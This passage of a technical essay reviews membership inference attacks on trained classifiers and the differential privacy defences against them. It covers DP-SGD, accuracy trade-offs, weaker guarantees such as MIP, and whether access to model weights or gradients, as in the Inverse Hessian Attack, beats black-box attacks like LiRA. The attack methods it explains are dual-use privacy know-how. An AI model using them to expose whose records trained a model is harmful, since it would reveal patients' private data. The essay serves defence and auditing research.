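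### Why the guarantee covers attackers with the weights

*What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the definition in which K is a set of possible weights. Any attack on a given patient accuses the patient for some settings of the weights and not for others. If K is the set of weights that lead to an accusation, the definition limits how much more likely an accusation becomes when the patient's file is in the training set. This limit applies whether the attack computes gradients, inspects activations or uses a method that nobody has invented yet.

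Nothing an attacker computes from the weights can weaken the guarantee, unless the attacker has some other access to the training data. This property is called post-processing. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every record except the target's, or who chose the whole dataset. But the noise must be added before anyone sees the weights. If a hospital trains a classifier normally and adds noise only to its answers, the guarantee covers only the answers.

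The guarantee also applies to a single record, and one person may have several. CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 each. If the guarantee for one image is ε = 1, a patient with three images has a weaker guarantee of ε = 3, because changing each image can multiply the probability of a given output by up to e.

### From ε to a limit on attacks

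Let t be an attack's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate, and take δ = 0. The definition applies both to the models that lead to an accusation and to those that don't, so

t ≤ e^ε × f

1 − f ≤ e^ε × (1 − t)

Adding the two lines gives 1 + (t − f) ≤ e^ε × [1 − (t − f)], and therefore

t − f ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

The advantage v is half of t − f. The bound also holds in the membership game, where the record is random, because replacing a member with a fresh record from the same population makes that member a non-member and changes only one training record. Yeom and colleagues used this step in 2017 to prove an earlier limit on t − f of e^ε − 1. That limit is uninformative once ε is above 0.69, because it then exceeds 1 and t − f cannot. For δ above zero, Kulynych and colleagues show that the numerator of the bound becomes e^ε − 1 + 2δ and that no smaller bound holds for every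 DP method.

The first inequality also limits attacks that label very few people as members. With δ included, it becomes t ≤ e^ε × f + δ, which *That which we call private* (2019) uses to bound an attacker's advantage. The table uses δ = 0.

| ε | Largest t − f | Largest v | Highest attack accuracy | Most members found at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
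| 1 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.4997 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee doesn't rule out an almost perfect attack, though such an attack may not exist against a particular model. At ε = 3, the limit on average accuracy is already weak, but the guarantee still prevents an attacker who wants few false positives from finding more than one member in fifty.

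The same limit applies to the generalization gap. For the baseline attack, t is the training accuracy and f is the test accuracy, so t − f is the gap. The expected gap is at most 5 percentage points with ε = 0.1 and at most 46 with ε = 1. The limit is on the average over training sets and training runs, so a single run could exceed it. Kulynych and colleagues extend the limit to any score between 0 and 1 that depends on a record and the model. It therefore also covers a classifier that has no accuracy gap but gives members and non-members different probabilities.

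DP guarantees a gap of exactly zero only when ε and δ are both zero. In that case, changing any one record has no effect on the model, so changing every record, one at a time, has no effect either.

### How DP-SGD works

Each step of ordinary training averages the gradients from a batch of records and moves the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The usual private version is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD).

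1. The trainer picks a batch at random and computes a separate gradient for each record.
2. The trainer clips the gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a limit C down to length C.
3. The trainer adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by the expected batch size. The result is a noisy average.
4. The trainer updates the weights with this average and repeats the process.
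5. A calculation called privacy accounting combines the privacy loss from all the steps into a total ε for a chosen δ.

Clipping limits the change one patient can make to the sum to at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size. The model cannot use layers that mix information across a batch, such as batch normalization, because they would let one patient affect other patients' gradients.

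The noise is large because it goes into every coordinate. In a network with a million weights, if C and σ both equal 1, the noise vector has a length of about 1,000. The sum of 1,000 patients' clipped gradients has a length of at most 1,000, and usually much less because the gradients point in different directions. Larger batches strengthen the signal without adding noise, but they also use each patient's record more often.

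Suppose each training step has ε = 1 for the patients in its batch, and each patient has a 1% chance of being in any batch. Because the attacker doesn't know which batches included the patient, the privacy loss per step falls to log(1 + 0.01 × (e − 1)), or about 0.017. Over 1,000 steps this adds up to 17. But the losses partly cancel, so a standard theorem reduces the total to about 2.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵, ignoring the small δ of each step. Modern accounting methods give tighter bounds, and they assume that the attacker sees every noisy update. The guarantee therefore also covers attackers who observe training, as long as they never see the updates without noise.

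A trainer can also choose the noise from a target for attack accuracy instead of ε. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, study training that uses each record once per pass, at a randomly chosen step. With M steps per pass and E passes, they prove that

attack accuracy ≤ ½ + ¼ √[(1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1]

With 100 steps per pass, ten passes and σ = 1, no attack can be right more than 60.8% of the time. Doubling σ lowers the limit to 54.2%. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) argues that choosing ε first and then converting it to attack risk makes trainers add more noise than they need.

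A limit of 60.8% by itself, though, would let an attacker find 21.6% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, so a hospital worried about confident accusations should set its target at a low FPR. Ertan and van Dijk also attacked models trained this way. On a linear model, the best possible attack came close to the exact theoretical limit, which is somewhat lower than the limit the formula gives. On ResNet-18, their attacks did little better than guessing.

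### What it costs in accuracy

Some loss of accuracy follows from the definition. If the classifier would get an unusual patient right 10% of the time without her file in the training data, including the file can raise this to at most 27% when ε = 1 and δ = 0. In the earlier example of a hospital with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom were the only ones of their kind, the classifier would get at least 73 of those 100 wrong on average. By Feldman's theorem, its test accuracy would then be at least 4.4 points below the best achievable.

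Accuracy losses in practice are much larger. The table gives test accuracies (%) from a 2022 project by DeepMind researchers, which papers in 2026 still use as a reference. JFT-4B is an internal Google collection of about four billion images.

| Test set | Public pretraining data | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 56.8 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 81.4 | 94.5 |
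| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 96.7 | over 99 |
| ImageNet | None | – | – | – | 32.4 | 67 |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B | 84.4 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 86.7 | about 91 |

The non-private figures come from other networks, so they are only a rough guide. The 94.5% is from Aerni and colleagues' undefended network, and the 67% is from Becker and colleagues' ImageNet network, which was not especially accurate. The figures for pretrained networks are roughly the best published by 2022.

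Without public data, training with DP at ε = 8 lowers accuracy by about 13 points on CIFAR-10 and at least 35 on ImageNet. The argument about rare cases can't explain this loss, because at ε = 8 a classifier could learn nearly all of them and still satisfy the definition. The loss more likely comes from DP-SGD, which clips gradients and adds noise to every coordinate, so better algorithms may recover some of it. For some convex problems, however, Voitovych and colleagues proved that neither DP nor untraceable records are possible beyond a certain accuracy.

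The DeepMind researchers raised DP-SGD's validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.8% to 79.7% by using larger batches, training on several altered copies of each picture, averaging the weights over time, and changing the network's layers, according to *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues concluded in 2021 that their own defence offered a better trade-off than DP-SGD, but that comparison predates these improvements.

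Later methods have beaten some of the results in the table. According to Mokhtari and colleagues, the best CIFAR-10 results without public data come from networks first trained on images generated by random processes. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) reports a new best private result on CIFAR-10 from a small network trained on synthetic versions of the images' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe each image.

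Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, report 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 88.2% at ε = 4 without public data. Their method protects the inputs but treats the labels as public, so these figures are not comparable with results for methods that protect both. In the hospital's case, the label may reveal the disease. The result also needs careful checking. The method adds noise to the network's outputs, but the gradients depend on the patient's file both directly and through those outputs, so the guarantee holds only if the proof covers both paths.

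### Does public pretraining remove the cost?

With ImageNet pretraining, a private CIFAR-10 classifier at ε = 1 is about as accurate as a non-private one trained from scratch. DeepMind (2022) described the 86.7% accuracy of its private classifier on ImageNet as "almost closing the gap with the best non-private performance". A pretrained network already recognizes many shapes and textures, so it has much less to learn during private training.

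But CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both contain photographs of everyday objects, so the public data closely resemble the private data. Mokhtari and colleagues tested whether public pretraining also helps with medical images. They measured AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. On CheXpert at ε = 1, their best network without public data scored 0.782, and an ImageNet-pretrained network scored about 0.785. On EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs, ImageNet pretraining raised the best score from 0.637 to 0.693 at ε = 1, and from 0.674 to 0.808 at ε = 8. The same pretrained network scored 0.836 when trained without differential privacy.

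The choice of public data and network also matters. Another network, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 0.863 on CheXpert at ε = 1. But a network pretrained on two billion captioned web images did no better than guessing on EyePACS when it had no private training.

Public pretraining therefore reduces the accuracy lost in protecting the hospital's patients, and the size of the reduction depends on how well the public data cover their cases. The people in the public data get no privacy guarantee. A photograph on the open web may show someone who never agreed to its use in training, and a model can memorize it like any other record. If one of the hospital's own images is also in the public data, that patient loses the guarantee too, because the image affects the weights before private training begins.

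The case for pretraining is strongest when the data really are safe to publish, such as images from patients who agreed to publication. Even then, public data are least likely to include the rarest tumours, so the classifier would still have to learn those from the hospital's own patients.

### DP-SGD with very little noise

Companies often deploy DP with an ε of 7 or more, and some have used values around 50. Aerni and colleagues allowed a much larger ε and treated DP-SGD as an ordinary defence, judged by how well it resists attacks. They reduced the noise until CIFAR-10 accuracy was high, then gave the models the same planted-picture test as RelaxLoss and the other defences. The last column is the share of planted members found at an FPR of 0.1%.

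| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Planted members found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, ε above 3,000 | 88.3 | 2.7 |
| DP-SGD, ε above 100 million | 91.1 | 9.5 |
| DP-SGD, tuned further for accuracy | 91.8 | 63.2 |
| HAMP, which lowers and disguises confidence | 88.0 | 28.5 |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6 | 74.1 |
| SELENA, which learns from networks that never saw the record | 92.9 | 52.7 |
| No defence | 94.1 | 100.0 |

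With an ε of 3,000, DP-SGD guarantees nothing useful, yet it leaked about a tenth as much as HAMP at similar accuracy. Its protection collapsed when Aerni and colleagues pushed its accuracy towards 92%, where SELENA was more accurate and leaked less. They think strong protection at very high accuracy is probably impossible, for the reasons Feldman gives.

Tests at more conventional settings support the same conclusion. In *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026), four attacks, including LiRA, did little better than guessing against models with an ε of about 6 to 9.

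The likely reason is that the formal guarantee assumes an unusually strong attacker and data chosen to make the attack easy. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses an attacker who knows only that the training set is a random half of some larger group. For one simple DP method and certain groups, the effective ε against this attacker is 75 times smaller, so an ε of 7.5 limits attack accuracy to 52.5% instead of 99.9%. In the paper's simulations, the benefit shrank as the data became more spread out and outliers became more likely, so it may be smallest for outliers, who most need the protection. The methods studied were also much simpler than training a deep network.

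Some tests cast doubt on how well DP protects models in practice. *Stolen Memories* (2019) used a white-box attack against DP models and concluded that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted". *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) found in a genomics exercise that ε = 200 cut attack accuracy by about 28% in relative terms, though the attack still worked, while the models mostly stayed 83–85% accurate. Lowering ε to 10 left the attack little better than guessing but made the models nearly useless.

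Low-noise DP-SGD is a sensible choice for a hospital that can't reach a meaningful ε without losing too much accuracy, but the evidence that it protects patients comes only from tests. Aerni and colleagues attacked their DP-SGD models with LiRA, which uses the final model's outputs. A small ε would also limit what attackers could learn by making better use of the weights, but an ε in the thousands gives no meaningful guarantee against them.

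### Guarantees aimed only at membership inference

Full DP reduces accuracy so much that some researchers have tried to prove weaker guarantees. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) describes a range of guarantees that depend on what the attacker already knows. DP is at one end of the range and protects against an attacker who knows every other training record. A weaker guarantee is enough against Lowy and colleagues' attacker, who knows only the larger group from which the training records were drawn.

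*Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (Izzo, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) defines a guarantee, membership inference privacy (MIP), that directly limits any attacker's average accuracy to at most 1/2 + η. MIP also assumes that the training set is a random half of a larger dataset. As with DP, further processing of a method's output can't weaken the guarantee, so it can cover attackers with the weights. Every DP method satisfies MIP for some η, but not every MIP method satisfies DP. In a constructed example, a standard way of achieving DP needs noise that grows exponentially with the number of records, while MIP needs a fixed amount. Izzo and colleagues left tests on practical models to later work.

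However, MIP allows rare but severe leaks. Suppose a method publishes the entire training set 2% of the time and otherwise publishes nothing. An attacker is right every time in the first case and half the time in the second, or 51% overall. The method therefore satisfies MIP with η = 0.01, but it violates DP with δ = 10⁻⁵.

The same weakness matters for confident attacks. With η = 0.01, MIP allows an attacker to find 2.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Pure DP with the same limit on average accuracy (ε of about 0.04) allows only 0.104%.

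MIP also hides only which half of the larger dataset someone was in, not whether they were in the dataset at all. If everyone in that dataset has cancer, an attacker who learns that someone was in it learns that they have cancer. With DP, adding the ε values of successive releases gives a limit on the total privacy loss. Izzo and colleagues have no such result for MIP, so a hospital that retrains its classifier every year couldn't say how much all the versions reveal together.

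## Can weights reveal more than outputs in principle?

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model, so weights never reveal less than outputs. With some learners they reveal more. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier might recommend to each new patient the treatment that worked for the most similar past patient, which requires storing the training records in the model. An attacker who has the model can look up whether a patient is in those records instead of guessing from the recommended treatments.

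A neural network's weights have room for data that never shows in its outputs. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, studied a malicious supplier of training software who hides data in the weights, for example in the last digits of each one. By writing data directly into the weights, they made a text classifier that leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents with no loss of accuracy. An honest model owner wouldn't knowingly use such software, so the harder question is whether ordinary training also leaves traces in the weights that the outputs don't show.

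### When the loss is enough

In *White-box vs Black-box* (2019), Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues proved that, under one assumption about training, an attacker who can see losses gains nothing from the weights. They assume that training is partly random, so the same records can lead to different weights, and that the probability of ending at particular weights θ is proportional to

exp(−total training loss of θ / T)

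The temperature T sets how random training is. If T is close to zero, training almost always ends near the lowest possible loss. A larger T makes weights with higher loss more likely.

For the proof, suppose an attacker doesn't know whether one patient's file was in the hospital's training data but knows all the other training records.

1. Without her file, training ends at weights θ with some probability p(θ), which depends on the losses of the other records.
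2. With her file, the total training loss also includes her loss, ℓ. This multiplies p(θ) by exp(−ℓ/T).
3. The new probabilities have to add up to 1, so the attacker divides by a constant Z, which is the average of exp(−her loss/T) over models trained without her.
4. The probability of θ with her file, divided by its probability without her file, is therefore exp(−ℓ/T)/Z. The factor p(θ), which contained everything else about the weights, has cancelled.
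5. Define the typical loss as τ = −T log Z. The logarithm of the ratio is then the best possible membership score:

score = (τ − ℓ)/T

6. The attacker adds the logarithm of the prior odds of membership to the score and converts the total, s, to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

For example, suppose models that never saw the patient's file typically give the right treatment a probability of about 30% (a loss of 1.2), the hospital's model gives it about 82% (a loss of 0.2), and T = 0.5. The score is (1.2 − 0.2)/0.5 = 2, so these weights are about 7.4 (e²) times as likely if her file was in the training data than if it was not. With even prior odds, the probability that she is a member is about 0.88. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, it is about 0.07.

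An attacker who doesn't know the other training records has to average over the possible training sets. The model's losses on other people's records also help, because they show which training sets are plausible, but the attacker can get those losses by querying the model. Under the 2019 assumption, the probability of the weights depends only on losses, so the weights contain no information about membership that isn't also in the losses.

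### The typical loss

The formula is harder to use than it looks because the attacker can compute ℓ from the target model but not τ, which describes how models not trained on this patient's data behave. In practice, the attacker has to estimate τ by training reference models, as LiRA does. If the attacker instead assumes that τ is the same for everybody, the score reduces to the loss attack, as Sablayrolles and colleagues point out. That attack is much weaker than LiRA at low false-positive rates.

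The typical loss also gives the most weight to the models with the lowest losses. Suppose half of the models trained without the patient give her a loss of 0.2 and the other half 2.2. The ordinary average is 1.2, but with T = 0.5 the typical loss is 0.54. An observed loss of 0.2 is therefore weaker evidence that her file was in the training data than the average would suggest, since half of the models reach that loss without it.

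Later researchers extended the theorem. *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020) makes the same kind of assumption about networks trained on several altered copies of each picture and proves that the best attack uses the losses on all the copies. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) applies a similar argument, with further approximations, to design attacks that use only the loss.

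### Where ordinary training differs

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, object that ordinary training doesn't produce the 2019 distribution. A method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics can produce it, by adding carefully scaled random noise at every step and gradually shrinking the step size towards zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) stops after a limited number of often large steps, and its randomness comes from which records are in each batch.

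This affects where the weights end up. A small change to the weights raises the training loss steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Under the 2019 distribution, the final weights vary a lot in the flat directions and very little in the steep ones. SGD also pulls the weights back harder in the steep directions, but the random differences between batches are larger there too. In the theory that Suri and colleagues use, these two effects nearly cancel when the steps are small, so the final weights vary about equally in every direction.

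A made-up model with two weights shows why this matters. Its training loss is steep in the first weight and flat in the second, and without the patient's file it is lowest at (0, 0). The loss on her file falls equally fast when either weight increases, but adding the file to the training set moves the lowest point mainly along the flat direction, where moving raises the loss on the other records least. In this example, it moves to (0.002, 0.2), and SGD scatters the final weights around the lowest point with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. The table compares two possible outcomes, assuming even prior odds.

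| Final weights | Squared distance from the lowest point without her file | Squared distance from the lowest point with her file | Probability that she is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.2) | 0.040 | 0.000 | 88% |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.040 | 0.079 | 12% |

Her loss is the same in both cases, so an attacker who knows only her loss can't tell them apart, while an attacker with the weights reaches opposite conclusions about the two.

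### The score for ordinary training

Suri and colleagues derive the best membership score for a network trained with SGD. The score makes the same comparison as the table, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training loss. Multiplying a record's gradient by the inverse of this matrix estimates how far, and in which direction, that record shifts the minimum of the training loss.

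The score has two main terms besides the loss. One measures the size of the record's pull. The other measures how far that pull lines up with the combined pull of the rest of the training data at the final weights. Leaving aside any penalty on large weights, the two terms are linked to distance by

size term + alignment term = n × (D₁ − D₀)

where D₁ is the squared distance from the final weights to the lowest point with the record, and D₀ is the squared distance to the lowest point without it. A negative sum points to membership.

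The alignment term is easiest to understand at the end of training, when the weights have settled and the gradients of all the training records roughly cancel. If the patient wasn't in the training set, the other records' gradients roughly cancel by themselves, but if she was, they leave a small remainder that balances her gradient. An attacker who has the weights and all the other records can add up those records' gradients and check for that remainder.

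The derivation needs several assumptions.

- Near the final weights, the training loss is approximately a quadratic bowl.
- SGD has run long enough for the weights to fluctuate steadily around the bottom of the bowl, in an approximately normal distribution.
- The training loss at the bottom is above zero, and each record's loss is close to the average.
- Removing one record changes neither the lowest loss nor the curvature.

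Suri and colleagues expect the last assumption to hold when the training set is large and the record isn't an outlier, but outliers are the records that attacks expose most. The third assumption is doubtful for the many image networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. At a training loss of exactly zero, the theory predicts that the final weights don't fluctuate.

The 2024 score is therefore unlikely to be exactly optimal for a real network. The argument behind it is still a good objection to the 2019 theorem, which assumes that the probability of the weights depends only on the losses. I find it less convincing as proof that black-box access is never enough. A two-class logistic regression on pictures of 784 pixels has 785 weights, and an attacker who receives exact probabilities can work them all out from 785 well-chosen queries. The argument does show that the loss on the target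 record isn't enough. Suri and colleagues say it is still unclear how far the best black-box attack falls short.

The best score changes again if the attacker also observes training. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) derives a gradient-based score for an attacker who sees successive versions of the weights. The paper's black-box attack uses only the record's loss under each version.

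### The Inverse Hessian Attack

Suri and colleagues turned their score into an attack that needs no reference models.

1. The attacker starts with the weights, the training settings and every training record other than the target.
2. The attacker computes the average gradient of those other records.
3. The attacker computes the Hessian and adds a small constant to its eigenvalues, which measure the curvature in different directions. Some of them are close to zero or slightly negative, which would otherwise make the inverse useless.
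4. For the target record, the attacker computes the loss, the size term and the alignment term, and combines them into a score.

They tested it on small models. The models for shopping records (Purchase-100) had 32 hidden units, and those for pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) had six. For MNIST-Odd, they used a logistic regression to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. LiRA used 127 reference models for each target. The table shows each attack's AUC (0.5 is guessing), followed by the share of members it found at an FPR of 0.1%.

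| Data | Simple loss attack | LiRA | Inverse Hessian Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 0.531; 0.00% | 0.644; 0.98% | 0.703; 7.52% |
| MNIST-Odd | 0.500; 0.09% | 0.568; 0.63% | 0.542; 0.51% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.507; 0.10% | 0.578; 0.63% | 0.594; 0.89% |

On Purchase-100, the attack found nearly eight times as many members as LiRA. On FashionMNIST, the two attacks' AUCs differ by less than the reported variation of about 0.02. LiRA did better on MNIST-Odd, which counts somewhat against the theory, because Suri and colleagues had chosen this model, with a squared-error loss, as especially likely to satisfy the quadratic assumption.

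The attack is also sensitive to the constant in step 3. On a four-layer network trained on a smaller set of shopping records, it found 0.16% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, while LiRA found 9.09%. When Suri and colleagues raised the constant from 0.2 to 0.5, the attack found 12.12%, although LiRA still had the higher AUC (0.843 against 0.768). They don't yet have a way to choose the constant before the attack.

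The other obstacle is computing time and memory. For the two-layer Purchase-100 model, computing the Hessian took 43 minutes, compared with 192 minutes to train LiRA's reference models. But the Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with ten million weights would need 100 trillion entries. An approximate version avoids storing the matrix and worked almost as well in most tests, but it took 85 seconds per record.

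#### Knowing the other training records

The attack requires far more knowledge than an outsider normally has. Suri and colleagues tested it on a two-layer network trained on the smaller set of shopping records, with an attacker who knows only some of the other training records.

| Share of the other records known | AUC | Members found at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.791 | 19.09% |
| 90% | 0.733 | 4.17% |
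| 80% | 0.692 | 1.59% |
| 60% | 0.638 | 0.86% |
| 20% | 0.577 | 0.11% |

On similar networks, LiRA had an AUC of 0.743 and found 2.79% of members. An attacker who knew 80% of the other records did worse than LiRA on both measures. An attacker who knew only 20% had an AUC slightly below the simple loss attack's 0.589.

The attack weakens so quickly because it relies on a sum of gradients. If the hospital has 1,000 patients and the attacker is missing only the target's file, any imbalance in the remaining gradients points to her. If the attacker is missing another 100 files, the sum also lacks their gradients, which together can easily hide the effect of one patient.

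The hospital has all the records, though, so it could use the attack to audit its own model. Suri and colleagues present it mainly as an auditing tool and don't claim it is a better attack for outsiders.

### The weights or the other records?

LiRA had neither the weights nor a list of the other training records, so the results on Purchase-100 don't show which of the two made the difference. Suri and colleagues tried to find out by giving black-box attacks the list as well. For each of 1,000 shopping records, they trained 100 reference models on all the other training records. They then used these models to run the offline version of LiRA and the L-attack from *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, which sets a cut-off for each record from its losses under the reference models.

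| Attack | Has the weights | Knows the other records | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Hessian Attack | Yes | Yes | 0.791 |
| Ordinary LiRA | No | No | 0.767 |
| L-attack | No | Yes | 0.737 |
| Offline LiRA with the new models | No | Yes | 0.633 |

Suri and colleagues conclude that the Inverse Hessian Attack does better mainly because it uses the weights. I don't think the comparison establishes this. Ordinary LiRA beat both of the black-box attacks that had more information than it did. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so neither attack can be close to the best possible with the information it had.

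A likely reason, suggested by Suri and colleagues, is that ordinary LiRA compares a record with both "in" and "out" models, while the L-attack uses only "out" models. An attacker who knows all the other records could train both kinds on exactly the right data. They didn't test this attack, which would make for a much fairer comparison. The AUC lead over ordinary LiRA is only 0.024, and with 1,000 records chance alone typically moves an AUC by about 0.015.

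In another, more informative experiment, they recomputed the score without some of its terms for the smaller set of shopping records.

| Terms used | AUC | Members found at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.591 | 0.09% |
| Alignment | 0.704 | 0.70% |
| Size and alignment | 0.779 | 16.65% |
| Size, alignment and loss | 0.791 | 19.00% |

The size term needs the weights but not the other records' gradients, although the Hessian still comes from the training data. Alone, it did about as well as the simple loss attack. The large gain came with the alignment term, which needs both the weights and the other records, because computing those records' gradients requires the weights. It therefore makes little sense to credit the gain to the weights or the other records alone.

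There is some evidence that the Inverse Hessian Attack picks up different information from LiRA. At an FPR of 5%, it found 23% of 500 members and LiRA found 22%, but only about 8% were found by both. This doesn't show whether the difference comes from having the weights or from knowing the other records. Someone who downloads a published model usually has the weights but not the other records, and the experiments show no advantage over LiRA for such an attacker.

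### How researchers still use the 2019 theorem

The theorem still influences which attacks researchers study. In their 2026 review, Jebreel and colleagues cover only black-box attacks, both because real attackers rarely have the weights and because they take the 2019 theorem to make black-box attacks nearly as effective as white-box ones. They omit the theorem's assumption about how training distributes the weights, and state its conclusion as a general fact in their survey of attacks.

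According to *ImpMIA*, earlier white-box attacks trail the best black-box attacks at low false-positive rates. This doesn't show that the weights contain no more information about membership than the outputs do, because the attacks may have failed to extract it. Similarly, the failure of early attacks on language models didn't show that those models leaked nothing.

Some defences also rely on the theorem. *Defending Membership Inference Attacks via Privacy-aware Sparsity Tuning* (2024) reproduces the proof and treats the loss gap as a measure of privacy risk, partly because the gap and the attacks' advantage rose together during ordinary training. Sablayrolles and colleagues proposed a guarantee that limits how far a record's loss can fall below its average loss under models trained without that record. If SGD leaves traces in the weights that don't show up in the loss, a defence can satisfy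 this guarantee and still expose members to an attacker who has the weights.

### When noise hides the losses

Noisy losses may reveal less than the weights, even where exact losses reveal as much. Yueksel proves that two learners' weights can contain exactly the same information about their training records while their noisy losses differ greatly in what they reveal.

One of them is the learner from the earlier example, which outputs the average of its training records. The other divides that average by its length raised to the power 2/3. The second model minimizes the training loss when the penalty is ¼‖θ‖⁴ instead of ½‖θ‖². Anyone who has one model can calculate the other exactly, so any membership test on one set of weights has an equally good counterpart for the other.

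With 1,000 training records of 64,000 numbers each, the average has a length of about 0.032. The second model is about ten times as long, so its losses also differ ten times as much between members and non-members. Suppose the hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the difference between the two losses in each pair, and the attacker must tell which record in the pair is the member.

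| Learner | Average difference in loss | Correct guesses from noisy losses | Correct guesses from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.001 | 54% | Nearly 100% |
| Lengthened average | 0.01 | 84% | Nearly 100% |

Yueksel's general result uses noise of n^(−2/3) for n records, or 0.01 when n is 1,000. With this noise, the first learner's losses reveal at most 3n^(1/3) bits about which record of each pair was the member, for every distribution in the family studied. The second learner's noisy losses reveal at least n/8 bits for one of those distributions. For a million records, that is at most 300 bits for the first learner and at least 125,000 for the second.

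The difference arises because noise hides only differences that are small compared with it. The two learners also minimize different losses, so a hospital couldn't simply switch from one to the other. For a single problem of the kind Yueksel studies, all accurate learners leak the same amount in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

Without noise, the link between weights and losses is much closer in these linear models. A test that uses the weights can label a record as a member when the model fits that record well enough. If the test finds 90% of members and wrongly labels 1% of non-members, an attacker who is given one member and one non-member and picks the record with the lower exact loss will be right at least 89% of the time. These rates don't measure the size of the difference in loss, so we can't use them to predict how much noise would hide it.

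A defence that adds noise to outputs can therefore work well against queries while leaving the weights unchanged. Yueksel warns that little information in the noisy losses "is not a privacy guarantee". Anyone who obtains the weights can compute the exact losses. Even an attacker limited to queries can average the noise away if the hospital adds new noise to each answer. Repeating a query 100 times would raise the success rate against the first learner from 54% to 84%.

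Blurring can still be worthwhile if the hospital keeps the weights to itself. Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, studied formal privacy for individual predictions rather than for the whole model. They showed that for some problems, including learning a single cut-off such as a blood-pressure threshold, predictions can be made private without the extra data their simplest method needs. That method trains several models on separate parts of the data and adds privacy only when it combines their predictions, so anyone who obtained the models could attack them directly.

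## Do attacks that use weights or gradients work better in practice?

Having the weights can't leave an attacker worse off, but it is less clear how much they help in practice. *White-box vs Black-box* proved that losses can be enough, but under an assumption that ordinary training doesn't meet. The Inverse Hessian Attack clearly beat LiRA in one test, but it did so by using nearly all the other training records. Other white-box attacks often rely on extra knowledge too, and many of their reported gains are over black-box attacks much weaker than LiRA.

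### Why members have smaller gradients

By the end of training, the hospital's classifier fits the patients it was trained on well, and small changes to its weights would barely alter its loss on them, so their gradients are small. A new patient's gradient is larger if the classifier fits that patient less well. Training only pushes the average gradient towards zero, so individual gradients could stay large and cancel out. They all become small when the network fits nearly every training record, as most undefended image networks do.

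The gradient for the last layer is simple enough to write down. Let p be the list of probabilities the model gives, y the list with 1 for the correct answer and 0 elsewhere, and h the activations that feed the last layer. Leaving aside the layer's constant terms,

length of gradient = ‖p − y‖ × ‖h‖

Suppose a model chooses between two treatments and gives the right one a probability of 99% for a member and 80% for a non-member. The entries of p − y are ±0.01 for the member and ±0.2 for the non-member, so if ‖h‖ is the same for both, the non-member's gradient is 20 times as long. But a black-box attacker who sees the probabilities can also calculate p − y. White-box access adds only h, so the length of this gradient mostly repeats information already in the loss.

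The full gradient has an entry for every weight and could contain much more information than the loss. *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023), which attacks image generators, points out that two records with the same loss can have different gradients. An attacker still has to find out which of those differences are related to membership.

### Learning from known members

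Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew much of the training data. For CIFAR-100, the attacker knew 25,000 of the 50,000 training pictures, along with 5,000 non-members. The attacker computed the target's activations and gradients on these pictures, trained a neural network on them to distinguish members from non-members, and used that network to classify other pictures.

Using activations barely improved the attack over using the model's output alone. On AlexNet, the attack was right 74.6% of the time using only the output, 74.1% using the layer before it, and 74.6% using the last three layers together. Nasr and colleagues explain that early layers detect simple features useful for any picture, while most of the information about members in later layers also reaches the output.

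Gradients helped more. The table gives attack accuracies (%), with the baseline attack's accuracy calculated from each model's training and test accuracy.

| Data and network | Gap (points) | Baseline attack | Black-box attack | All layers' outputs | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 55 | 77.5 | 74.2 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 16 | 58.0 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 64.3 |
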